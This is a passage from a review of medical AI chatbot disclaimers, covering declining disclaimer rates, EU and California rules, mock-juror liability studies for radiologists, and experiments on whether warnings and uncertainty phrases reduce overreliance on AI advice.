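| OpenAI | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0% (GPT-4.5) | 34% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 0% (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 26.9% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 7.3% (Claude 3 Opus) | 1.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15% to 24% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
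| xAI | 6% (Grok Beta) | 0% (Grok 3) | 22.2% (Grok Beta) | 0% (Grok 3) |

The 1.05% figure for images doesn't match the study's own results for individual models. Averaged over the three kinds of image, the four 2025 models added disclaimers to about 10% of their answers. Nearly all of those disclaimers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the other three companies' models had almost stopped adding them. Gemini 2.0 Flash added one to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays, up from its predecessor's 54.1%.

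The decline in disclaimer rates for questions is also less smooth than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Flash raised the 2024 average so much that most other models from that year must already have had rates close to zero. Sharma and colleagues estimate a decline of 8.1 percentage points a year, but they fitted that line to four yearly averages. Disclaimers clearly became rarer, though the timing seems to have depended on the company.

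Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through the developer interface (API). A patient using the ChatGPT website would still have seen the fixed warning under the chat box, whatever the answer contained.

Disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms and treatment (14.1% across all models) and mental health (12.6%). They were rarer for test results (5.2%), emergencies (4.8%) and medication safety (2.5%), where a wrong answer can do harm quickly. When interpreting images, models added disclaimers more often if the disease was more serious. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 52% of mammograms in BI-RADS category 5, which is highly suggestive of cancer, compared with 34% of mammograms overall. If the model was responding to visible signs of cancer, it would have been less likely to give a disclaimer to a woman whose cancer it had missed.

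#### The link with accuracy

Models that diagnosed images more accurately included fewer disclaimers. The correlation between accuracy and disclaimers was −0.64 across all images and −0.70 for mammograms, but it was weaker and not statistically significant for chest X-rays and skin images. Sharma and colleagues see a danger in this, because even an accurate model is no substitute for professional advice and people may take a missing disclaimer as a sign of authority. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is.

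The correlation compares whole models, so it can't show that accuracy caused the change. Newer models were both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers, and another change over the same years could have produced the same pattern. The correlation also doesn't show whether a given model added disclaimers more often to wrong or dangerous answers, where they would be most useful. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) examined this with ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost unrelated to the share that could have harmed the patient.

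#### Why companies may have dropped them

Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether companies removed the disclaimers deliberately, because the companies do not publish how their safety features work. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell reports that Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who has studied how people use AI for medical advice, thinks the companies may be competing for trust. Pataranutaporn said that without disclaimers, people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more.

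The companies have given little explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI and Google declined to comment for its April 2026 article on chatbots and medical questions, and that xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. Anthropic said that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits as an AI when people ask medical questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had explicitly done so in 1.8% of its answers to such questions in the test by Sharma and colleagues a year earlier, though Anthropic may have meant something broader than the researchers' definition.

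#### Later measurements

A model can advise seeing a doctor without saying that it isn't one, so the measured rate of warnings depends heavily on which of these a study counts. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient messages about undiagnosed symptoms to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional. Grok 3, which was in both studies, produced no disclaimers for Sharma and colleagues, but 89% of its answers to Reis and colleagues told the patient plainly or urgently to get medical help.

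For a patient, the referral is probably the more useful sentence, since it gives them something to do. But when nearly every answer includes a referral, it does little to identify the people who need one. The researchers judged that online advice was enough to begin with for 34% of the messages, yet most of the models still usually recommended a doctor in those cases. The models were more likely to recommend urgent care in the most serious cases. Reis and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial.

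Newer models may be less likely to include disclaimers when a question contains an image. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, tested ten models on questions about low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 included them in at least 84% of their answers to written questions and in none of their answers to questions with images. Those three models answered only five image questions each, 15 in total, but these questions are the most like a patient uploading a scan.

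### Informing users, assigning the check and limiting liability

A warning informs people if it changes how likely they think an answer is to be wrong. The warning that a system "can make mistakes" does this only for people who thought it couldn't. Nina Kottler gives the example of a tool that fails on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. Telling radiologists this would be a much better warning, because they can see the blur in a scan and know when to be careful.

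Other warnings assign the job of checking the AI's output to the user, as in "Check important info", or to the physician, as in Transpara's intended-use statement. This makes sense when that person can do the check. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, but a patient may upload a scan because she can't get an appointment with the professional the provider wants her to consult. In a hospital, the AI company can assign the duty to the hospital by contract, and the hospital then assigns it to a radiologist, who may have no say over how many scans are on the day's list.

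OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also use warnings to limit their liability, partly by telling users not to rely on a chatbot for legal advice, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Bloomberg that people bear "some level of responsibility" for understanding that the machine is not their lawyer or doctor. That seems fair for a user who ignores a clear warning about a known weakness. Pataranutaporn objects that when companies leave the judgement to users, "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice".

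These purposes call for different wording. A broad warning best protects a company from lawsuits because it covers every error the system could make, but a person deciding what to check needs a warning about specific errors. A company may also fear that a precise list of known failures would help a plaintiff prove that it knew about the defect. One sentence can serve several purposes, and a warning that protects the company may also be true. But the company can get much of the legal benefit even if nobody reads the warning, while users benefit only if they read it.

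### What the law requires

Gitau notes that the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires humans to oversee it. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The design must also help those people stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

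Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted set August 2027 as the start date for AI in these devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

It is also much easier to make people aware of a bias than to get them to resist it. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken a course on evaluating AI output, and those who got flawed advice still scored lower. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of the AI's errors the overseer should catch, so a company might argue that a page on automation bias in the manual and a button for rejecting the AI's finding are enough. Gitau adds that the Act leaves open how to divide responsibility between the clinician, the developer and the hospital when a patient is harmed.

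California has a narrower law, AB 3030, in force since January 2025. It applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The notice must appear at the start of a letter or email, and must stay on the screen throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

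AB 3030 also exempts any message that a licensed health professional has read and reviewed, which gives clinics a good reason to have someone review it. But the patient then gets no notice that AI was used, however brief the review was. If a tired doctor approves an AI-drafted explanation of a scan without noticing an invented finding, the patient will reasonably assume that the doctor wrote it. The law also doesn't protect someone who pastes a report into a chatbot at home, because it covers health care providers, not chatbot companies.

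### How jurors treat a radiologist who disagreed with AI

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the injury. Traditional doctrine places liability for a misread scan on the clinician, according to the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2025), but AI complicates this because the clinician no longer makes the decision alone. Few courts have ruled on who is liable when AI is involved, so researchers have turned to mock jurors.

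Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with false AI labels, worked with Grayson Baird and other colleagues on the best-known of these studies. They recruited 1,334 members of the public to act as jurors. Each read about a lawsuit by a patient or the patient's family against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The versions of each case differed only in the information about AI.

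The table shows how often they sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What jurors read about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its clearances are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
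| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors sided against a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI flag more often than against one who had worked without AI, by 16.6 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed the finding, jurors treated the radiologist about the same as if there had been no AI.

Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were false removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, it lowered the figure by only 5.6 points, leaving it above the level without AI. Bernstein and his colleagues suggest that jurors may have seen the two diseases and their outcomes differently. The cancer patient died, while the brain bleed patient survived with brain damage.

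Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), is that people tend to think of AI as magic, and error rates remind them that it makes mistakes, as radiologists do. This fits the 50% figure well but the 1% figure less well, because a system whose clearances are right 99% of the time sounds very reliable. Jurors who read the 1% figure may instead have concluded that the bleed was hard to see, or that the radiologist had good reason to trust the AI's clearance.

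Real error rates could help the defence even more. In the earlier breast screening example, about 91% of the AI's flags were false alarms. A lawyer could explain to a jury that a radiologist who followed up every flag would recall hundreds of healthy women. The experiment did not test whether a general statement that AI can make mistakes would have the same effect.

AI may also make a missed finding look more obvious than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that it is hard to convince jurors that an expert could reasonably have missed an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it for themselves. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer could show the jury a box the AI drew around the tumour on the day the radiologist called the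 scan normal.

#### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

The same team then tested whether blame depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. They gave 282 people the brain bleed case, in which the AI had flagged the scan correctly. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors blamed the radiologist who read the scan once, while 53% blamed the one who read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

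The 53% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so a second reading may remove most of the extra blame. But a second reading takes time, and a hospital may have bought the AI to save time. Jurors were rewarding visible effort, which is a reasonable way to judge carelessness, even though the radiologist missed the bleed after two readings as well as after one.

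These studies have limits as forecasts of real verdicts. The participants decided individually after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, though jurors' attitudes can still affect them because lawyers settle partly based on what they think a jury would do.

### Blame for overriding AI and blame for following it

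A radiologist who overrides a correct AI flag risks a lawsuit in which the flag is the patient's best evidence. If the radiologist follows a wrong answer instead, it is hard to blame the software, because the intended-use statement and the contract leave the decision to the human. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the AI's seller, the hospital or regulators. Radiologists disagree about whether this is right. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

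The two risks do not seem to be equal. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor either accepted the advice or chose the other dose. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings from 1,202 American adults:

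| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI's advice raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points for either dose. A doctor who gave a non-standard dose on the AI's advice scored slightly higher than one who gave the standard dose against its advice, though that difference could be due to chance. The effects are modest, and all four averages are above the midpoint of the scale.

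Tacconelli and colleagues put the same case to 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians rated a doctor who gave the non-standard dose about 0.8 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose. When the doctor gave the standard dose, the AI's agreement made no significant difference. Experts are therefore also susceptible to the effect, although these physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may have been unusually comfortable with AI.

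Legal incentives push radiologists to accept the AI's flags. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you", Baird told Penn State. He and Bernstein both expect more defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and tests mainly to protect themselves. Some readers in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study described the same pressure. As a result, patients face worry and unnecessary procedures.

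Jurors did not, however, blame a radiologist more for missing a finding that the AI also missed than for missing it without AI. Liability therefore gives radiologists no additional reason to search scans on which the AI marks nothing. The reader studies most consistently found that AI made radiologists worse on these scans.

None of these mock-jury studies covers a patient harmed because a doctor believed an AI's false alarm, for instance by a complication of an unnecessary biopsy. Jurors might be harsh on a doctor who performed an invasive procedure on a healthy patient because of AI advice. The evidence that following AI is legally safer therefore applies mainly to missed disease and to treatment decisions like the chemotherapy dose.

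### Attempts to shift the liability

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). When a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for the resulting errors.

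An American Medical Association (AMA) framework from October proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses.

The AMA's best argument concerns errors that a doctor can't detect. An AI system may recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete lab results, and the doctor may have no way to see what data it used. A triage tool may rate a case's urgency wrongly before the attending doctor has heard of the patient. In such cases the developer or the hospital is better placed to prevent the mistake, and liability would give them a reason to do so. The demand for performance data could also help doctors in court, since jurors were more lenient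 when they knew the AI's error rate.

On the other hand, a doctor who can't be sued has less reason to check the AI's work. Whether the doctor is protected would depend largely on what "as intended" means. If the manufacturer tells physicians in the intended-use statement not to rely on the software alone, a radiologist who signed off its result without looking at the scan was not using it as intended and might get no protection. But a manufacturer could apply the same statement to almost any error by arguing that a physician who exercised proper judgement would have caught it.

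In a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told him that courts around the country are nonetheless concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

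## Whether warnings change what users do

A warning protects users only if it changes what they do when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this in several randomised experiments, mostly on students and other lay people. Warnings made people somewhat more careful in some experiments and had no detectable effect in others. In the two experiments that also included a group without AI, people who had AI and a warning did worse than that group on the questions the AI got wrong.

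### From a warning to a caught error

Suppose a patient pastes her MRI report into a chatbot, which wrongly tells her that a finding is harmless. For the line under the chat box to help her, six things have to happen:

1. She notices the warning.
2. She understands it, including that a "mistake" can be a fluent, detailed and completely false statement.
3. She thinks it applies to this answer.
4. She decides to check.
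5. She has the means to check, such as a doctor she can ask.
6. The check reveals the error.

If 80% of people get through each of six steps, only 26% get through all of them (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows how quickly small losses add up and how little a company can gain by improving one step. A warning so prominent that everyone notices it would raise the total only to 33%, because people would still drop out at the other five steps. A single bad step can change the total much more. If only one patient in ten can reach someone able to check the answer, the total falls from 26% to about 3%.

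Some people would have caught the error without a warning, for instance because the answer contradicted what their doctor had told them, so the 26% does not measure the effect of the warning alone. People can also avoid a wrong answer by rejecting it without checking, but someone who does this will reject right answers too.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, similarly separate doubting an answer, checking it, checking it successfully and relying on it. They were mainly interested in chatbots provided by organisations such as hospitals or airlines. Few studies of those exist, so most of the 18 studies they reviewed come from other settings, such as AI-assisted search and quizzes. All 18 measured reliance, but the reviewers classified only six as examining checking and two as examining doubt. Researchers therefore usually can't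 tell which step went wrong when a warning fails.

TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) brought the review to a wider audience. The review's main finding on warnings was that general ones had the weakest and most mixed effects of all the measures studied. That describes the evidence fairly, but only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning. The others tested measures such as cited sources, explanations and highlighted words.

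A few studies suggest at what point warnings stop affecting people. In an experiment that the review covers, Spearing and colleagues (2025) lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but this did not reduce the influence of specific false claims written by AI. Participants seem to have accepted that AI can be wrong without applying this to the claims they were reading.

Some users doubt an AI's answers but don't act on their doubts. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and recorded what 77 people did while they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, with a search engine available on the same screen. The people who relied most on the chatbot often pasted in whole paragraphs, and some hesitated over the false information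 but accepted it. A clearer warning would probably not have helped those who hesitated, since they already suspected something.

### Why a constant warning can't identify the wrong answer

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the same warning appears under all 100. A user who sees the warning under one answer learns nothing about whether that answer is wrong, because the chance is 10% both before and after she sees it.

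The general rule is easiest to write in terms of odds, which here start at 10 wrong answers to 90 right ones, or 1 to 9:

odds of error given the warning = odds of error before × (share of wrong answers with the warning ÷ share of right answers with the warning)

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't change the odds that a particular answer is wrong. A selective warning that appeared on 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would multiply those odds by four.

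| Warning | Wrong answers that carry it | Right answers that carry it | Chance that an answer with the warning is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 10% |
| Selective | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 31% |

Most of the answers that carry the selective warning are still right, but a user with time to check only a quarter of the answers would know which ones to check.

A constant warning can still correct a user who thinks the system never makes mistakes. After that, it can only make her more cautious about every answer, and whether this helps depends on how she responds. In the earlier example, a radiologist and an AI disagree on 20 of the 100 scans, and the AI is right on 15 of those 20. A radiologist who always follows the AI gets 90 of the 100 scans right. Suppose a warning leads her to reject the AI's answer in one disagreement out of five, without looking any more closely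 at the scans. Of the four answers she rejects, on average one was wrong and three were right, so her score falls to 88.

If the warning leads her to look at the scans again instead, she could reach 91, like the radiologist who checks well. A constant warning therefore works only if people respond by checking and can recognise the errors. The exception is when the AI is worse than its user, because then distrust alone is enough.

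### The Deusto experiments

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments at the University of Deusto in Spain. Lay participants played the part of clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether each had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled each of 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same nearly even mix of cells. The researchers then had participants classify 25 more pictures without the AI, to see whether they had picked up its mistake.

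The table shows how often people misclassified the type of picture that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
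| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment provides only weak evidence that wording matters. "20% wrong" and "80% correct" describe the same system, and the results of the groups who read them did not differ significantly. The only significant difference between groups came in the second half of the AI-assisted part, when people who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who had read neither description.

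In the second experiment, the general warning cut errors by more than a third while the AI was on. When the third experiment repeated the second with new participants, those who were warned and those who weren't made almost the same number of errors with the AI on, and both groups did far worse than people who had no AI.

Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people once the AI was off. In the third experiment, unwarned participants then made significantly more errors than those who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. Comparing warned participants directly with unwarned ones is a better test of the warning, and that difference (15% against 24%) was not statistically significant. Together, the three experiments make some benefit likely, but its size is very uncertain.

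Participants knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and still followed many of its wrong answers. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both AI groups said they had noticed the AI making errors, and they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%. In the first experiment, the group that had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated it best of the three groups but made the most errors. A general warning gives people information that most of these participants had already worked out.

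Seeing an AI fail may affect people more than reading that it can. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which participants followed incorrect recommendations despite a description of the AI's limits, but were more reluctant to do so if their first impression of the AI had been bad. In the Deusto experiments, the researchers had the AI make no errors on the first ten pictures to avoid creating a bad first impression.

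The task was also unusually favorable to warnings, because people could do it almost perfectly alone and lost nothing by ignoring the AI. With a harder task and a more knowledgeable AI, the same caution could have made them get fewer answers right.

### ChatGPT's own warning

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the warning that ChatGPT users see. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Half of the students saw the message with a prominent copy of the warning.

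Students switched in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it. But the confidence interval is compatible with a true switching rate of anywhere from about 8% to 32% among warned students, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction.

The title is also too strong because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not accepting a wrong answer. The warning did not noticeably change how often students took ChatGPT's advice, but the trial can't show whether the warning would have helped them resist bad advice. The students were already sceptical of ChatGPT, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that a warning could hardly lower its credibility further. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed, against 51% of those who didn't see it, though this difference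 was not quite statistically significant.

### Reminders at the end of each answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 American crowdworkers to answer two hard logic questions from the law school admission test and to count the beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was randomly either good or bad. For one group, it always ended with a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the user's full context.

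The researchers divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they can tell the two apart. If people become equally wary of all advice, they follow less of both kinds and the ratio stays the same.

The reminder significantly raised the ratio on the logic questions, even though it was the same for good and bad advice. It probably made people go back and check the argument, which they could do because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it. On the jars, the reminder made people move less towards the AI's number, but it did not help them tell good numbers from bad. People can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar, so a reminder to check the AI's number could only make them more cautious.

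That explanation fits the fifth step well, but it rests on only two questions of each kind. The better ratio also did not detectably improve final accuracy. Across all groups, people got 46% of the logic questions right with the AI's help. They would have got 62% right if they had always sided with whichever was correct, their own answer or the AI's. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such measures generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which is true of the experiment as a whole but leaves out the reminder's success on the logic questions.

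In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested similar reminders on students in a university database course in Toronto, who had a stake in their answers because the assignment earned bonus marks. The students were given a GPT-4 tutor, and 199 completed the assignment. They answered the first question alone, then revised their answer after talking to the tutor. For about half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to double-check.

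The tutor did badly on this question, and students on average lost marks by consulting it. Those who got reminders lost 0.05 of a mark out of 1, while the others lost 0.14. With a p-value of 0.06, the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, although Bo, Wan and Anderson later cited the study as finding that reminders reduce overreliance. Students with reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22, possibly because they were questioning its answers more closely.

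Another possible cause is the instruction the researchers used to produce the reminders. It told the model to mention its limitations, which might also have made its other answers more tentative. No student mentioned the reminders in their written comments, though several asked for guaranteed accuracy or an easier way to check, and one wanted any mistakes to count against the tutor instead of the student. The students' confidence in their answers rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale after they used the tutor, even though their marks fell.

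### "I'm not sure, but..."

A model can also word a particular answer as uncertain. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024; not the team that studied brain aneurysms) tested this with 404 American adults who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but".

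Participants without AI answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those whose AI never expressed doubt. Accuracy was 72.8% when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, a statistically significant improvement over the AI that never did. It was 67.9% when the AI expressed doubt impersonally, but that improvement could be due to chance.

The next table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and its estimates are imprecise.

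| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

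When the AI was wrong, adding "I'm not sure, but" to its answer raised users' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. People without AI still did better, at 64.7%, so the phrase reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

The phrases also made people reject some right answers. By these estimates, a first-person phrase raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. It would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong on more than about 26% of questions. For impersonal phrases, the threshold is about 43%. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, which is above both thresholds. If an AI that is wrong on 10% of questions began every answer with "I'm not sure, but", accuracy would fall by about two points on these figures. The actual drop may be smaller, since Kim and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when the AI was right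 when they compared whole groups.

Other studies suggest similar drawbacks. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trusting a chatbot made participants more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so a warning that lowers trust in every answer would probably help when the chatbot is wrong and hurt when it is right. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues (2024) in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

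#### Did people check?

Participants in the experiment also reported whether they had searched the internet. Those without AI said they had for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for those whose AI never expressed doubt. In the first-person group, participants reported searching 34% of the time when the AI's answer expressed doubt and 23% of the time when it didn't. So the phrase prompted some people to look further, but in most cases they still didn't search.

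However, people do not report their own checking very reliably. Participants with AI said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two thirds of the questions, but they clicked on a link for only about a third. One participant, who would probably have said that they had checked, explained that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

#### Matching the doubt to the error

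Kim and colleagues placed the phrases at random, so an answer that began with "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other. A model that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should do better, because those expressions of doubt would work like the selective warning above. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the study showed a systematic gap between how reliable language models' answers were and how reliable people believed them to be. When the wording of an answer matched the model's internal confidence, the gap narrowed and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

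Expressions of uncertainty can help only if the model has some indication that it is wrong. In the experiment with radiographers, the AI was once 99.3% confident in a wrong answer, and stating such confidence in words would make the error more convincing. Kim and colleagues also note earlier research finding that the doubts language models express correspond poorly to their actual errors.

Developers can also describe the kinds of cases where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave people such descriptions in three tasks, and that people became better at spotting errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. These descriptions could help even if the system can't detect its own errors, because the user can recognise the type of case.

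### Habituation

People tend to stop noticing a signal that they see constantly and that rarely matters. A warning shown with every answer is very prone to this. In the earlier breast screening example, a notice on each clearance saying that the AI can miss cancers would accompany a correct clearance 787 times out of 788, so radiologists would probably soon ignore it. This should happen faster as the AI becomes more accurate.

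The experiments above were so short that they provide almost no evidence about habituation. Participants typically spent about 10 to 20 minutes on the online ones. Because the warnings were still new to participants, the results probably overstate how much the same warnings would affect someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year.

The warning's effect may have faded in the third Deusto experiment, where participants made more errors in the second half of the AI-assisted part than in the first, even if they had read the warning. But they had read it only once, at the start, so they may have forgotten it or come to trust an AI that was usually right. In the first experiment, the students who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong stayed equally cautious throughout.

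Bo, Wan and Anderson, who also did not test habituation, suggest varying the wording of warnings or showing them only when errors are especially likely. Varied wording might hold people's attention longer, but it still wouldn't help them identify which answer is wrong. Showing warnings only when errors are likely would address both problems.

### Warnings as a sign of honesty

A warning might also backfire if people take it as evidence that a system is honest about its limits. Todkar (2026) makes this argument in *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory survey of 52 people. Each read about ten short paragraphs on finance, medicine or AI, some with a disclaimer in small print, bold print or a banner at the top. They reported how much they trusted each paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

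The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to its reported influence. Ratings ranged from 3.12 out of 5 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with a bold one. A rating of 3.12 for a disclaimer that wasn't there suggests that people misunderstood the question or did not take it seriously.

The evidence for the honesty effect comes from participants' written comments. Todkar gives one example, a respondent who said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Some people clearly can react this way. But the survey did not test whether disclaimers led anyone to accept a false statement, so it can't support the subtitle's claim that disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions".

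Kim and colleagues' larger experiment gives little support to the idea. Expressions of doubt did not significantly change how trustworthy people thought the AI was, and first-person expressions made people less willing to use it. When asked why the AI expressed doubt, 102 of 186 participants said it had been unable to answer the question properly, for instance because it had found conflicting information. Only a few thought it was trying to seem thoughtful, protect its credibility or avoid liability.

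### Would warnings work on radiologists?

The evidence so far comes from people who are not experts in the task. The Deusto participants, the crowdworkers and the people answering medical questions were lay people. The Toronto students were still learning the subject they were tested on, and the medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' study come closest to doctors.

The trial in Pakistan that NEJM Clinician summarised involved practising physicians but did not compare those who saw a warning with those who didn't. Still, if their 20-hour course on AI was not enough to prevent overreliance, a one-sentence warning is unlikely to prevent it.

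*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, looked at radiologists' attitudes to AI. Vicente and Matute cite it as evidence that encouraging a negative attitude does not reliably stop people from accepting incorrect advice. A warning about a particular tool is different from a general attitude to AI, though, and radiologists might respond better to it.

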